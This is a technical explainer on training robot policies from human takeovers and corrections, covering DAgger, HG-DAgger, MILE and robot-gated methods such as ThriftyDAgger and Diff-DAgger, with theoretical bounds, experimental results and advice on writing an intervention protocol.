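# Learning from human interventions and corrections during robot deployment

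## Why robots need corrections as well as demonstrations

Learning from interventions is a way of training robots in which a human operator watches a robot work and steps in when it starts to fail. Engineers then retrain the robot on a recording of the intervention. This is a form of imitation learning, in which a machine learns a skill from examples of someone performing it. Researchers have applied learning from interventions to robot arms, humanoids and self-driving cars.

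Retraining changes the robot's policy, the learned program that turns what the robot senses into its next actions. The policy runs in a loop. It computes an action from the sensors' observation, the motors carry out the action, and the sensors then observe the slightly changed world. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) separates this loop from training. While the robot runs, new observations change its next action but not the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training uses recordings to change those parameters.

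### Copying demonstrations

Most of those recordings are demonstrations, in which a human performs the whole task by controlling the robot while a computer logs each observation o and each action a. Behaviour cloning treats the log as an ordinary prediction problem. In its simplest form, as Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, set it out, cloning cuts the demonstrations into pairs (oₜ, aₜ), one for each time step t, and looks for the policy π that maximises

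Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

which is the total log-probability that the policy gives to the actions the human took. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the task succeeded, or to what happens after the action.

### How small errors grow

Supervised learning normally assumes that the inputs a model receives in use resemble its training data. A robot policy breaks this assumption because its actions affect which inputs it receives next. One slightly wrong movement puts the robot in a state the demonstrations never covered. Its next prediction is therefore worse, which takes the robot even further from the demonstrations. This gap between the situations in the training data and those the policy reaches by its own actions is called distribution shift.

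Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained controllers for two video games, and both controllers reached situations that the demonstrations barely covered. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, the controller learned to steer from a human's laps on a track that floats in space. More laps did not reduce its falls, because the laps were all much alike and contained almost no recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The controller trained on its play often ended up pressed against obstacles, with no example of how to get unstuck.

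Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, had already bounded the damage. Let T be the number of steps in the task, let each step cost something between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost of an attempt. Let ε be the probability that the clone picks a different action from the operator, averaged over the states that the operator visits. Then

J(clone) ≤ J(operator) + T²ε.

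The expected total loss can grow with T² because the cloned policy has roughly an ε chance of making its first mistake at each of T steps, and after that mistake it may incur the maximum loss on every remaining step, of which there are at most T.

With T = 200 and ε = 0.001, the clone would make an average of 0.2 mistakes per attempt on the operator's own states, or one every five attempts. Under the bound, the extra cost could be as high as 40, out of a possible 200. Some problems do behave this way. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 construction by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence from its own previous output. For the same T and ε, its formula gives about 18 expected mistakes.

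### DAgger: labelling the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) as a remedy. The learner's own behaviour determines which states enter the data, and the operator supplies the right action for each.

1. The operator demonstrates the task, and cloning produces a first policy.
2. That policy runs the task, mistakes included, while the computer records every state it visits.
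3. The operator labels each recorded state with the action he or she would have taken there.
4. The labelled states join all the data from earlier rounds.
5. Cloning runs again on the whole collection, and the new policy goes back to step 2.

After the last round, the engineers keep the policy that does best in validation, which may not be the newest. Optionally, the operator can control a random share of the steps during step 2, with that share shrinking each round. On Mario, halving the share each round gave an average distance of 3,030 per stage, compared with 2,980 without operator control. A full stage is about 4,200 to 4,300. The difference may be because, without operator control, the early data was filled with Mario stuck in one spot. On the kart track, with one lap of new data per round, the policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15.

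The corresponding guarantee is

J(DAgger policy) ≤ J(operator) + uTε + O(1),

where O(1) is a term that does not grow with T. The new symbol u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the operator takes control straight afterwards and finishes the task. For a cardboard flap folded the wrong way, which a person can refold in a moment, u is small. For a torn sheet it may be as large as the rest of the task. With T = 200 and ε = 0.001 again, the main term is 0.2 when u = 1, 2 when u = 10, and 40 when u = 200, at which point DAgger's advantage over cloning has gone.

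### What the bounds assume

Using 0.001 for ε in both formulas favors DAgger, because ε means something different in each. In the cloning bound, it is the error on states from the demonstrations. In DAgger's bound, it is the error of the best available policy on the states that the learners reached, which are messier and probably harder to fit. DAgger's proof also assumes a strongly convex loss (a training objective shaped like a bowl with one lowest point), and deep neural networks don't satisfy this assumption. The proof requires on the order of uT rounds, which means hundreds in the worked case, although 15 were enough for the kart. Both results are upper limits, so a clone can do far better than T²ε.

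Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning with the logarithmic loss above can achieve linear growth in T, provided the operator always acts the same way in the same state and the policy class can represent that behaviour. Under those conditions, no interactive method does better without further assumptions. But human operators do not always act the same way in the same state, and if their choices vary at random, quadratic growth can return.

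Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reached a much more pessimistic result for robots. Foster and colleagues' analysis relies on matching the operator's choices exactly, which is feasible for discrete choices such as chess moves but not for continuous ones such as joint angles. With continuous actions, the errors of a smooth, deterministic clone can grow exponentially with T, even in a physical system that damps out disturbances by itself. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from the operator's ordinary demonstrations can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case. They propose using demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path or, for stable systems, a more complex kind of policy.

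These are worst cases constructed for a proof, and they do not predict how a particular robot will perform. The kart track example offers a simpler and better practical argument for corrections. Skilled demonstrators rarely get into trouble, so their recordings rarely show how to recover from it.

### From labels to interventions

DAgger's third step is easy for a planning program and very hard for a person. In *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), one of the tasks given to a robot at the company Physical Intelligence was folding cardboard boxes. The robot has two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, and takes commands 50 times a second. A person labelling its states in real time would have to produce 700 numbers a second. An attempt can last 600 seconds, so a person labelling afterwards would have to go through up to 30,000 states.

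*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) discusses a driver who must give steering labels while the learner controls the car. Because turning the wheel has no effect on the car, the driver's labels come late and then overshoot. Many of them are for states that no competent driver would enter. The driver also can't steer the car away from something the learner is about to hit.

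The alternative is to let the driver intervene. An intervention is any operator input that changes what the robot does while its policy is running, and a takeover is an intervention in which the operator has full control and the policy has none. When the car begins to skid, the driver takes over, brings it back to the middle of the track and returns control. The driver can now feel the car respond, and the recorded actions form one continuous recovery. The human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger) algorithm uses the driver's actions during takeovers as DAgger's new labels.

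With interventions, labels exist only where the operator chose to act, and once a takeover begins, the operator determines which states come next. DAgger's guarantee assumes labels across all the states the learner visits, so it does not automatically apply here. The operator must also stay alert, though this is less work than constant labelling.

### Large policies and action chunks

The policies in Ross and colleagues' games were linear models, but many current robots run a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the type to RT-2 in 2023. Developers take a model already trained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot data. Recent VLAs mostly have 3 to 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning a VLA on demonstrations is still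 behaviour cloning, so the policy is still subject to distribution shift.

Most VLAs for handling objects output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions computed from one observation:

Aₜ = [aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁].

The robot executes all or part of a chunk of k actions before the policy uses a new observation. At 50 commands a second, a chunk of 50 actions would cover one second. Chunks let a model that computes only a few times a second control a robot that needs dozens of commands a second.

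Action chunks also reduce compounding error, so they are an alternative to corrections. In simulations by Lazzati and colleagues, switching from single-step to chunked policies raised success from 68.9% to 89.2% on Libero-90, a set of 90 household-style tasks. Chunking helps partly because human demonstrators pause, for example between gripping a drawer handle and pulling it. Every frame of the pause looks the same, so a single-step policy cannot tell when to end it. Chunked actions are also based on slightly older observations, from when the robot had drifted less. In the smooth, deterministic systems that Lazzati and colleagues analyse, worst-case error over T steps grows like 2ᵀ for single-step policies and like (k+1) to the power T/k for policies with chunks of k actions. For T = 20 and k = 10, these factors are about a million and 121, ignoring constants.

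Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) go further in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, concluding that repeated interaction with the operator is unnecessary in theory. Action chunking is enough when the physical system is stable. Otherwise, adding random noise to the robot's movements during demonstrations makes the operator show how to recover from small deviations. In a simulated running task, this performed as well as more elaborate interactive methods.

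That is a serious objection to collecting corrections at all, but it applies only to small deviations around a path the operator already takes. A little noise seems unlikely to produce two cardboard sheets stuck together, or a box collapsed halfway through folding. Chunking also leaves many failures. In Lazzati and colleagues' tests on Robomimic, another simulated benchmark, it raised success from 28.0% to 75.2% on the tool-hanging task, but only from 3.3% to 12.6% on the transport task.

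### One round with a box-folding robot

Amin and colleagues' robot stands in a fixed place, with one camera between its arms and another on each wrist. It must fold a flattened cardboard sheet into a box, attach a label and put the box in a crate within 600 seconds. Before the first round, the engineers take a VLA pretrained on many robots and tasks and fine-tune it on demonstrations of box assembly.

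The round begins when they deploy this policy and record its attempts. An operator watches some attempts, and the others run unsupervised. Suppose that 40 seconds into a watched attempt, the robot picks up two sheets that have stuck together. The operator notices and takes over at 43 seconds, peels off the spare sheet, and returns control at 55 seconds. The policy then finishes the box. Here the operator is the gate, which is the rule or person that decides when control passes between the policy and the human.

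The parts of the recording before 43 seconds and after 55 seconds are autonomous segments, in which the policy acted alone. The last three seconds before the takeover (150 time steps) are the pre-intervention segment, which contains the mistake. The 12 seconds of operator control are the correction, which provides 600 time steps of training data about a situation that the demonstrations may never have included.

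The engineers then mark each attempt as a success or a failure and add it to the demonstrations. Amin and colleagues can keep the autonomous segments as well as the corrections because their method also uses reinforcement learning, which learns from how attempts turn out. They expect corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and show the policy things it would not have found by itself. Taking over is disruptive, the quality of interventions varies even among skilled operators, and interventions do little to make the robot faster.

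Amin and colleagues then retrain from the pretrained model on all the data collected so far, instead of continuing from the last round's policy. They found that this helps to prevent drift over several rounds.

The new policy needs to be tested before it replaces the old one. Engineers can measure its unassisted success rate, the share of trials it completes when no human may intervene, and check for regressions, where it does worse in situations the earlier policy handled. If it passes, they deploy it, the operator resumes watching, and the next round starts. Amin and colleagues report that even one round often brings a significant improvement.

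## When the operator decides to take over

The operator in the box-folding example intervened three seconds after the robot picked up two sheets. Someone else might have stepped in at once, or waited to see whether the spare sheet would fall off. Under human gating, the person watching alone decides when to intervene. That decision also shapes the training data, since every correction starts from a state in which somebody chose to act. Automatic gates, such as Reward-DAgger's, leave the decision to a program.

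### HG-DAgger

In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) set out the standard form of human gating. They were partly objecting to DAgger's optional mixing of control, in which the car obeys the driver at only a random share of the time steps. The steering then seems to lag, and the driver's overcorrections go into the data as labels. HG-DAgger lets the driver decide when to take control and keep it until he or she chooses to give it back.

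Let x be the full situation as the operator perceives it, and o the narrower observation that the policy receives. The operator regards some set of situations P as safe. The gate g(x) is 0 inside P and 1 outside it, and the car executes

a = g(x) · π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) · π(o)

where π_H is the operator's behaviour and π is the current policy. Nobody writes P down. It stands for the operator's judgement at that moment.

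The rounds follow DAgger's pattern, but the computer stores pairs (o, operator's action) only from the takeovers. Each takeover lasts until the car is back somewhere safe and stable. The computer also logs how uncertain the policy was at the moment of each takeover.

The difference between x and o can cause trouble. If the operator swerves around something the policy's sensors don't register, the correction contains an action the policy cannot predict.

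To measure uncertainty, Kelly and colleagues built the policy from an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained to do the same job. The networks' outputs usually disagree most where training data is thin. With two outputs, steering and speed, the policy's "doubt" is

d(o) = √(v_steer² + v_speed²)

where each v is the variance of that output across the networks. The doubt threshold τ is the average of d over the last quarter of the logged takeovers, so with 40 takeovers it would use the final ten. Earlier takeovers count for less because they came from policies that resembled the final one less.

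Kelly and colleagues used the threshold in HG-DAgger to examine the finished policy, not to decide who drives, and suggested that a later system could use it to switch to a more cautious controller. In simulation, they started the car from similar positions on either side of the threshold. The policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre from the low-doubt positions and 7.5 from the high-doubt ones, so the moments when people took over did contain information about where the policy was dangerous. However, a slow operator would probably make the threshold too lenient, because the car would already be further from familiar situations at takeover and the logged doubt would be higher.

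The task was to weave between stationary cars, about 30 metres apart, on a two-lane, one-way road. Cloning on 10,000 labels produced an initial policy, and each method then received up to 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than either cloning or DAgger. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the driver controlled a smaller share of the steps. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the lag effect caused this instability, although they did not isolate it.

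The HG-DAgger experiments also included a real car with simulated obstacles. The cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger did neither. The published rates imply that the cloned policy and DAgger each drove only about a kilometre, so the difference between one collision and none is very weak evidence that HG-DAgger avoids collisions better.

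### Human gating on many tasks

Much better evidence came from robot arms. *BC-Z* (Jang, Irpan and colleagues, 2022) was an early large-scale use of human gating, with 12 robots, seven operators and 100 tasks involving household objects. The operator stood behind the robot with virtual-reality controllers and held down an override switch to take control. After 11,108 demonstrations, the team collected 14,769 more episodes over 16 rounds with the operator supervising.

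Jang and colleagues then compared two datasets with the same number of episodes. Training on demonstrations alone gave a 27% success rate at placing a bottle in a bowl, while training on half demonstrations and half supervised episodes gave 53%. Across eight tasks, the success rates were 23% and 47%.

Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, ran a similar comparison on eight tasks with three kinds of robot, including a wheeled robot with two arms. Adding 100 demonstrations raised success by an average of 32.7 percentage points, while adding 100 trajectories collected over four rounds of HG-DAgger raised it by 68.3 points. On a simulated task of opening a fridge and picking up a radio, the extra demonstrations lowered success from 39.6% to 30.4%, while the corrections raised it to 90.0%. The comparison matches the number of trajectories, not the hours of human attention, but takeover time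 per episode fell by 72% over the four rounds.

Jang and colleagues found that policies with fewer interventions per episode had higher success rates, and they propose using the intervention rate as a live measure of progress. But they counted an episode as a success only if it needed no intervention, so part of the correlation follows from the definition. A more patient operator would also lower the intervention rate, even if the policy had not improved.

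### Early or late

An early takeover can prevent damage, but nobody finds out whether the policy would have recovered on its own. It may also waste the operator's time on a situation the policy already handles. A late takeover makes it clear that the policy would not have recovered, but the correction then starts from a state that may be hard to recover from.

Late corrections can also teach a robot the wrong behaviour. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give the example of a car drifting off its path towards a tree. If the operator steers away just before the crash, the recording shows how to avoid a tree at the last moment but not how to stop drifting.

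Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of delay by training HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size from a simulated walking humanoid. A program played the operator, and intervened when

c(sₜ₋w, aₜ₋w) + … + c(sₜ, aₜ) > α

where c is the error at each step, w is the length of a window of recent steps, and α is the amount of error the operator tolerates. A higher α gives later interventions. The reward was 4,165 with low delay, 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with high delay, and the termination figure rose from 2.14 to 6.69. The programmed operator gave good corrections however late it started. A person might do worse from a bad position, in which case the true cost of delay would be higher.

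This favours early takeovers, but there is evidence that people can step in too soon. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people the same recorded runs of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Each person could intervene once per run by giving the robot a new waypoint. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced operators, who more often gave the robot time to free itself. The robot explored more with help from these two groups than it did alone, while help from novices made no significant difference. In one of the four scenarios, the robot did better without any human help.

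Jiang and colleagues measured how interventions affected the mission, while Zhu and colleagues looked at what the policy learned. A takeover that the mission didn't need may still produce a useful correction. It seems sensible for the operator to act early on mistakes that get worse or cause damage, and to wait when the robot stalls harmlessly, since waiting loses only time and lets the operator see what the policy can do.

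### Delay, attention and skill

Operators do not fully control when they take over. In Zhu and colleagues' traffic simulation, the human supervisor sometimes failed to react in time, and sometimes noticed a mistake developing slowly but waited to see if the car would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) also notes that, because of reaction time, the recorded recovery includes unwanted states. In Kelly and colleagues' threshold test, run at 4 to 5 metres per second, each second of delay uses up 4 to 5 of the 30 metres between obstacles.

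The equipment adds a short delay of its own. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the time from an operator's first input until the robot moved roughly as commanded. The median was 0.15 seconds with HG-DAgger, in a system that deliberately smoothed the change of control. This excludes the time the operator took to notice the problem, which is probably much longer.

Operators may also take longer to intervene in later rounds. As the policy improves and failures become rarer, operators have more reason to trust it and less to do, so they may watch less closely. Zhu and colleagues built this assumption into their data collection by raising α over time, but they did not measure whether delays grew.

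People also seem to judge a stretch of behaviour rather than a single action. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising three simulated tasks. Takeovers tended to follow a stall or a loss of progress, while the quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same at takeovers as at other times. In held-out data, a rule based on the current action caught 45% of takeovers. A rule based on recent progress caught 61%, but more than four in five of the takeovers this second rule predicted did not happen. The study had participants step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, which may have encouraged this pattern. Participants in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) described similar cues, such as a robot stopping, slowing down or going back over ground it had covered.

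The timing of corrections still varies a great deal. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) draws on data from 120 people who could correct a robot at any time as it followed pre-planned motions. They made 3,585 corrections over 7,435 episodes, some early in the motion and some late.

The corrections vary in quality too. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how long the task would take after each human action, compared with the best action of a trained reference policy. On average, the estimate was 3.16 times as long for actions during interventions and 1.91 times as long for actions in ordinary demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal than before. This measure probably overstates the problem, because a person with a different but workable strategy would also score badly.

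When Smith and colleagues retrained policies on HG-DAgger corrections from novices, full-task success at scooping almonds into a bag fell to 0% in both rounds they tested. With corrections from trained operators, success on the same task was 15% after five rounds. The trained operators used virtual-reality controllers and the novices used a desktop 3D mouse, so skill may not explain the whole gap. Confidence is a poor guide to who should supervise. In Jiang and colleagues' study, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 and experienced operators rated theirs at 6.8.

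Constant watching is tiring even when nothing goes wrong. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, people reported significantly lower workload when a learned system alerted them than when they had to watch without alerts. Most of Jiang and colleagues' participants, especially the novices, also preferred the robot to ask.

### MILE: learning from the operator's silence

HG-DAgger discards every step at which the operator did not intervene. But an attentive operator who leaves the robot alone has in effect judged its behaviour good enough. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) turns this judgement into training data by modelling when and how people intervene.

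Their model compares the action the operator would take with the action the operator expects from the robot. It uses the expected action because the operator has to decide before seeing the robot's next movement. An article from RASC, a robotics centre at the University of Southern California, gives the example of a robot arm moving quickly towards a glass on a countertop. Most people would step in if the glass were full, because they would expect a collision and a spill, but fewer would if it were empty.

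Let ν = 1 mean that the operator intervenes in state s. Let π_h be the operator's own policy and π̂ the operator's mental model of the robot. Then

P(ν = 1 | s) = E over a from π_h of Φ( E over a′ from π̂ of [ln π_h(a | s) − ln π_h(a′ | s)] − c )

where E denotes an average, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The constant c represents the effort of intervening. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people choose actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value, so the difference between the two logarithms equals the difference in value between the actions. The method therefore needs no separate reward function.

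In an example with c = 3, the operator would choose a certain action with probability 0.6. If the operator expects the robot to take an action that he or she would choose with probability 0.3, the difference is ln(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.7, and the chance of intervening is Φ(0.7 − 3), or about 1%. If the operator would choose the expected action with probability only 0.005, the difference is about 4.8 and the chance rises to 96%. The full formula averages this over all the actions the operator might have in mind.

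Training fits two neural networks together. One is the new policy π_θ, which stands in for π_h, and the other represents the mental model. With p as the predicted probability of intervention, the loss for continuous actions is

J = λJ₁ + (1 − λ)J₂, with λ = 0.5

J₁ = −mean[ν ln p + (1 − ν) ln(1 − p)]

J₂ = −mean[ln π_θ(a_h | s)]

J₂ is ordinary cloning of the operator's actions a_h during interventions. J₁ covers every step, including those where the operator did nothing. At those steps, ν is 0 and the loss falls as p falls. Training can lower p by making π_θ give more probability to the actions the operator expected from the robot. After training, the robot runs π_θ without the mental model.

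In four simulated tasks with only a few episodes of data, MILE matched or beat every method it was compared with, including HG-DAgger. However, the simulated operators followed MILE's own intervention model, which gave it an advantage. A more convincing test used a real arm and a human operator. The arm had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole, which the starting policy could not do. With three trajectories per round, MILE reached 80% success after four rounds, while the other imitation methods barely improved. None of the methods could reuse old demonstrations during this retraining. In a simulated drawer-opening task where the other imitation methods had demonstrations, they became competitive with MILE.

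In a study with ten people, the model predicted interventions better than a neural network classifier and a rule that always predicted no intervention. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that it considers only the current state, while people may wait to see whether a failure is recoverable. Teegavarapu and colleagues' results also suggest this limitation, although they did not test MILE. Engineers also have to tune c for each task, and the settings ranged from 3 to 150. The most important weakness in practice may be that MILE treats an operator who has looked away as approving of the robot's actions.

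### Writing an intervention protocol

None of these studies compares complete protocols, but their results suggest what one should contain. It should first name triggers that different people would recognise in the same way:

- **Take over immediately** if the robot is about to hit, drop or tear something, or if a small error is clearly growing.
- **Take over after a fixed wait** if the robot has stopped or keeps repeating a failed movement. Jiang and colleagues used ten seconds as their baseline for a stuck robot, but this would be far too long for a peg-insertion task that takes 24 seconds in total.
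- **Leave the robot alone** if it is slow or does the task in an unusual way but is still making progress.

Before collecting data, operators can watch the same recorded failures and compare when each would have stepped in. They should also practise on the device they will use. Where failures have minor consequences, some attempts should run without any interventions so that operators can see which mistakes the policy recovers from. Adding such attempts to Zhu and colleagues' training method cut the share of runs that ended in a crash or off the road from 50% to 34% in a highway simulation.

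Kelly and colleagues' rule is to hand back control when the car is somewhere safe and stable. For an arm, this could mean that the gripper holds the object firmly, or holds nothing, and that the arm is in a position the demonstrations cover. The RaC method is stricter, requiring the operator to return the robot to a familiar state first, then correct the mistake and end the attempt. The handover should also be hard to trigger by accident. Ai and colleagues' controller detects the operator's touch and waits briefly after release, so that a momentary loss of grip does not return control to the policy. Their policy then plans again from the corrected state, which matters for policies that output action chunks because the rest of an old chunk would no longer fit.

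| When | What to log |
|---|---|
| Every time step | Observation, command executed, action the policy proposed, and who had control |
| Takeover | Time, operator, trigger, and the policy's uncertainty if available |
| Handback | Time, and why the operator considered it safe |
| After the attempt | Success or failure, how late the takeover was, and any periods when nobody was watching |

Zhu and colleagues rate how late a takeover was on four levels, because people are bad at estimating exact numbers. Level 1 is a minor mistake, level 2 a serious one that would soon cause a crash, level 3 an emergency, and level 4 a takeover that came too late. Operators can add these ratings after the session, but the ratings need to be accurate. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the operator's ratings with the level they had planned in advance, their method's average distance on the simulated highway fell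 from 928 to 706 units, still above HG-DAgger's 510. Success labels also need checking. Jang and colleagues' operators sometimes recorded failures as successes, so the team built a viewer to find and fix these errors.

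## When the robot asks for help

Robot gating spares the operator the constant watching that human gating requires. A program computes a score at every step and, when the score crosses a threshold, stops the policy and calls the operator, who may be doing something else. Ideally, the score would measure how likely the policy is to fail, but nobody can observe that directly, so each method uses a substitute.

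### Disagreement and doubt

An early substitute was the difference between the policy's action and the operator's. In the SafeDAgger algorithm, which Zhang and Cho (2016) introduced in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, an observation o counts as safe if

‖π(o) − π_H(o)‖² ≤ τ

where the left side is the squared distance between the two actions. The operator's action π_H(o) is unknown while the policy drives, so a second neural network learns to predict whether the condition holds, using recordings that contain the operator's action. When the network predicts "unsafe", the operator drives, and those steps become training data.

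Zhang and Cho used a racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the operator. The first cloned policy drove badly alone. With the gate, it completed every lap, and the program drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds, the policy drove perfectly without help.

Their τ of 0.0025 allows a steering error of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. That may be harmless on an open road and dangerous next to a wall. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) raised this objection in *EnsembleDAgger* and added a second condition. Their policy is an ensemble of networks with mean action ā and variance σ², and it may act only if

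‖ā − a_H‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ

where a_H is the operator's action and χ is the limit on doubt. On a simulated pendulum, the variance condition alone kept the policy close to situations in its training data. The disagreement condition alone let it act in scattered and often dangerous regions, where its output happened to match the operator's.

The full rule doesn't save the operator any work, because the operator has to supply an action at every time step, as *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes. The variance condition can run without the operator, but it treats unfamiliar situations as dangerous and familiar ones as safe. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this fails at bottlenecks, where even a good operator has to pass close to failure. If every demonstration included placing an object on a crowded shelf, the variance would be low, but a small error could still knock something over.

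### Fewer switches and a fixed budget

Being called away also costs the operator time. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure the total burden as

B = L · C + D

where C is the number of switches of control in either direction, L is the time each switch takes, and D is the time the operator spends acting. Ten takeovers of two actions each cost 20L + 20, while two takeovers of ten actions each cost 4L + 20. With L = 5, these come to 120 and 40.

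SafeDAgger switches control often because it uses the same prediction to start and end a takeover. LazyDAgger starts takeovers the same way, but once the operator is acting, it compares the operator's action with the one the policy proposes. It returns control only when the difference falls below a second, stricter threshold. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 avoids frequent switching in a similar way.

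On a real fabric-folding task, LazyDAgger's rule led to 8 successes in 10 trials with 21 switches, compared with 2 successes and 53 switches for SafeDAgger's. The operator performed more actions with LazyDAgger's rule, 43 against 34. Hoque and colleagues did not retrain the policy in this test, so it measures how well the rules help a robot complete the task, not how well the policy learns from the corrections.

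To deal with bottlenecks, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, add a measure of risk. They train a value function, a learned estimate of how well the task will go from a given situation. Here Q(s, a) estimates the probability of eventually reaching the goal after action a in state s, discounted so that later success counts for less. The gate fires if

Novelty(s) > δ or 1 − Q(s, π(s)) > β

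where novelty is the variance across an ensemble. The operator chooses a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the program sets δ and β at the 99th percentile of the values from states the policy has visited. With 10,000 such states, 100 would lie above each threshold. Either condition can fire the gate, so the total can exceed the budget. In one experiment, novelty caused switches at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

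In that experiment, a simulated robot had to place a ring over a cylinder. The unassisted success rate was 73% with ThriftyDAgger, 57% with HG-DAgger, 48% with LazyDAgger and 24% with SafeDAgger. Removing either novelty or risk lowered ThriftyDAgger's result to 49%. However, ThriftyDAgger collected 43.6 operator actions per successful training episode, compared with 20.3 for HG-DAgger, so some of its lead over HG-DAgger may come from more data.

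The practical benefit was clearer when ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, they helped the robots complete an average of 9.2 tasks while also playing a card-matching game. The average was only 5.1 with HG-DAgger, even though they watched the robots constantly and had no game to play.

### False alarms, missed failures and delay

Variance can mislead when a task has more than one good solution. Suppose three of five networks steer left around an obstacle (−1) and two steer right (+1). The variance is 0.96, although every network has chosen a workable route. If the training data contains many such cases, a threshold based on that data will be very high, and the gate may miss real failures.

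Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, avoid comparing networks. Their method works with a diffusion policy, which produces an action chunk by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. The gate takes the chunk a that the policy has just produced, adds fresh noise ε, and measures how well the network can undo it:

loss(o, a) = average of ‖f(ε, a, t) − f_θ(o, √αₜ · a + √(1 − αₜ) · ε, t)‖²

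Here t is the noise level, αₜ sets the proportions of action and noise, f is the correct output and f_θ is the network's output. Training minimised this error, so it should be low for familiar situations, including those with two good routes. In most of the tasks, the gate fires when the loss exceeds the 99th percentile of the training data's losses twice in a row. Requiring two high losses filters out brief fluctuations.

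Lee and colleagues ran three gates on 100 simulated episodes per task, without letting anyone intervene. Each cell below gives the share of failed episodes in which the gate fired, then the share of successful episodes in which it fired unnecessarily.

| Task | Diff-DAgger | Ensemble variance | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 88% / 23% | 81% / 69% | 95% / 79% |
| Pushing, one demonstrator | 83% / 8% | 100% / 89% | 100% / 98% |
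| Pushing, two demonstrators | 100% / 48% | 29% / 10% | 58% / 34% |
| Plugging in a charger | 68% / 18% | 22% / 73% | 26% / 69% |

The variance gate missed 71% of failures on the task where the two demonstrators turned the object in opposite directions. All three gates used the same threshold settings on each task, and those settings may not have suited the other two gates.

Lee and colleagues consider missed failures worse than false alarms. A false alarm still produces an ordinary demonstration, while a missed failure lets the robot drift far from any useful situation. But false alarms take up more of the operator's time as the policy improves. If a policy succeeds in 95 of 100 episodes, and a gate catches 90% of failures but also fires in 20% of successes, the operator would get 19 unnecessary calls and four or five useful ones, and might reasonably start ignoring the calls.

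These rates also count a very late call for help as a success. In one charger episode, Diff-DAgger called for help at 9.1 seconds, when the charger slipped in the gripper. ThriftyDAgger called at 14.7 seconds, after the robot had dropped the charger, and the variance gate had not called for help when the episode timed out at 25 seconds.

### Gates that go out of date

A threshold that suits one policy may be wrong for the next. Suppose the 99th percentile of a policy's denoising loss is 0.10, and retraining lowers it to 0.05. A loss of 0.08 is now unusual, but under the old threshold the robot would not ask for help. SafeDAgger's predictor has a similar problem, since it learned where the old policy disagreed with the operator. Zhang and Cho therefore retrain it every round, and Lee and colleagues reset their threshold after every policy update.

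The adaptive intervention mechanism (AIM), from Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, makes this updating part of training. Its function Q(s, a) predicts whether the operator would object to an action. Training minimises

mean of (Q(s, a_H) + 1)² + mean of d · (Q(s, a_π) − 1)²

where a_H is the operator's action, a_π is the current policy's, and d is 1 if they differ by more than a set amount and 0 otherwise. This pushes Q towards −1 for the operator's actions and +1 for policy actions that differ from them. Another loss term passes high values back to earlier states, so the gate can fire before the mistake. The gate fires when Q exceeds the 95th percentile of its values on states the policy has visited.

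As the policy improves, d becomes 0 more often and Q falls. But the threshold also falls, and about 5% of the stored states always lie above it. The robot can ask for help less often only if it reaches such states less often.

In a driving simulation with 2,000 steps of operator time, AIM's policy succeeded in 82% of unassisted trials, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger. HG-DAgger reached 61%, and its 2,000 steps included time the operator spent watching. The operators were all trained networks, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they did no experiments with people.

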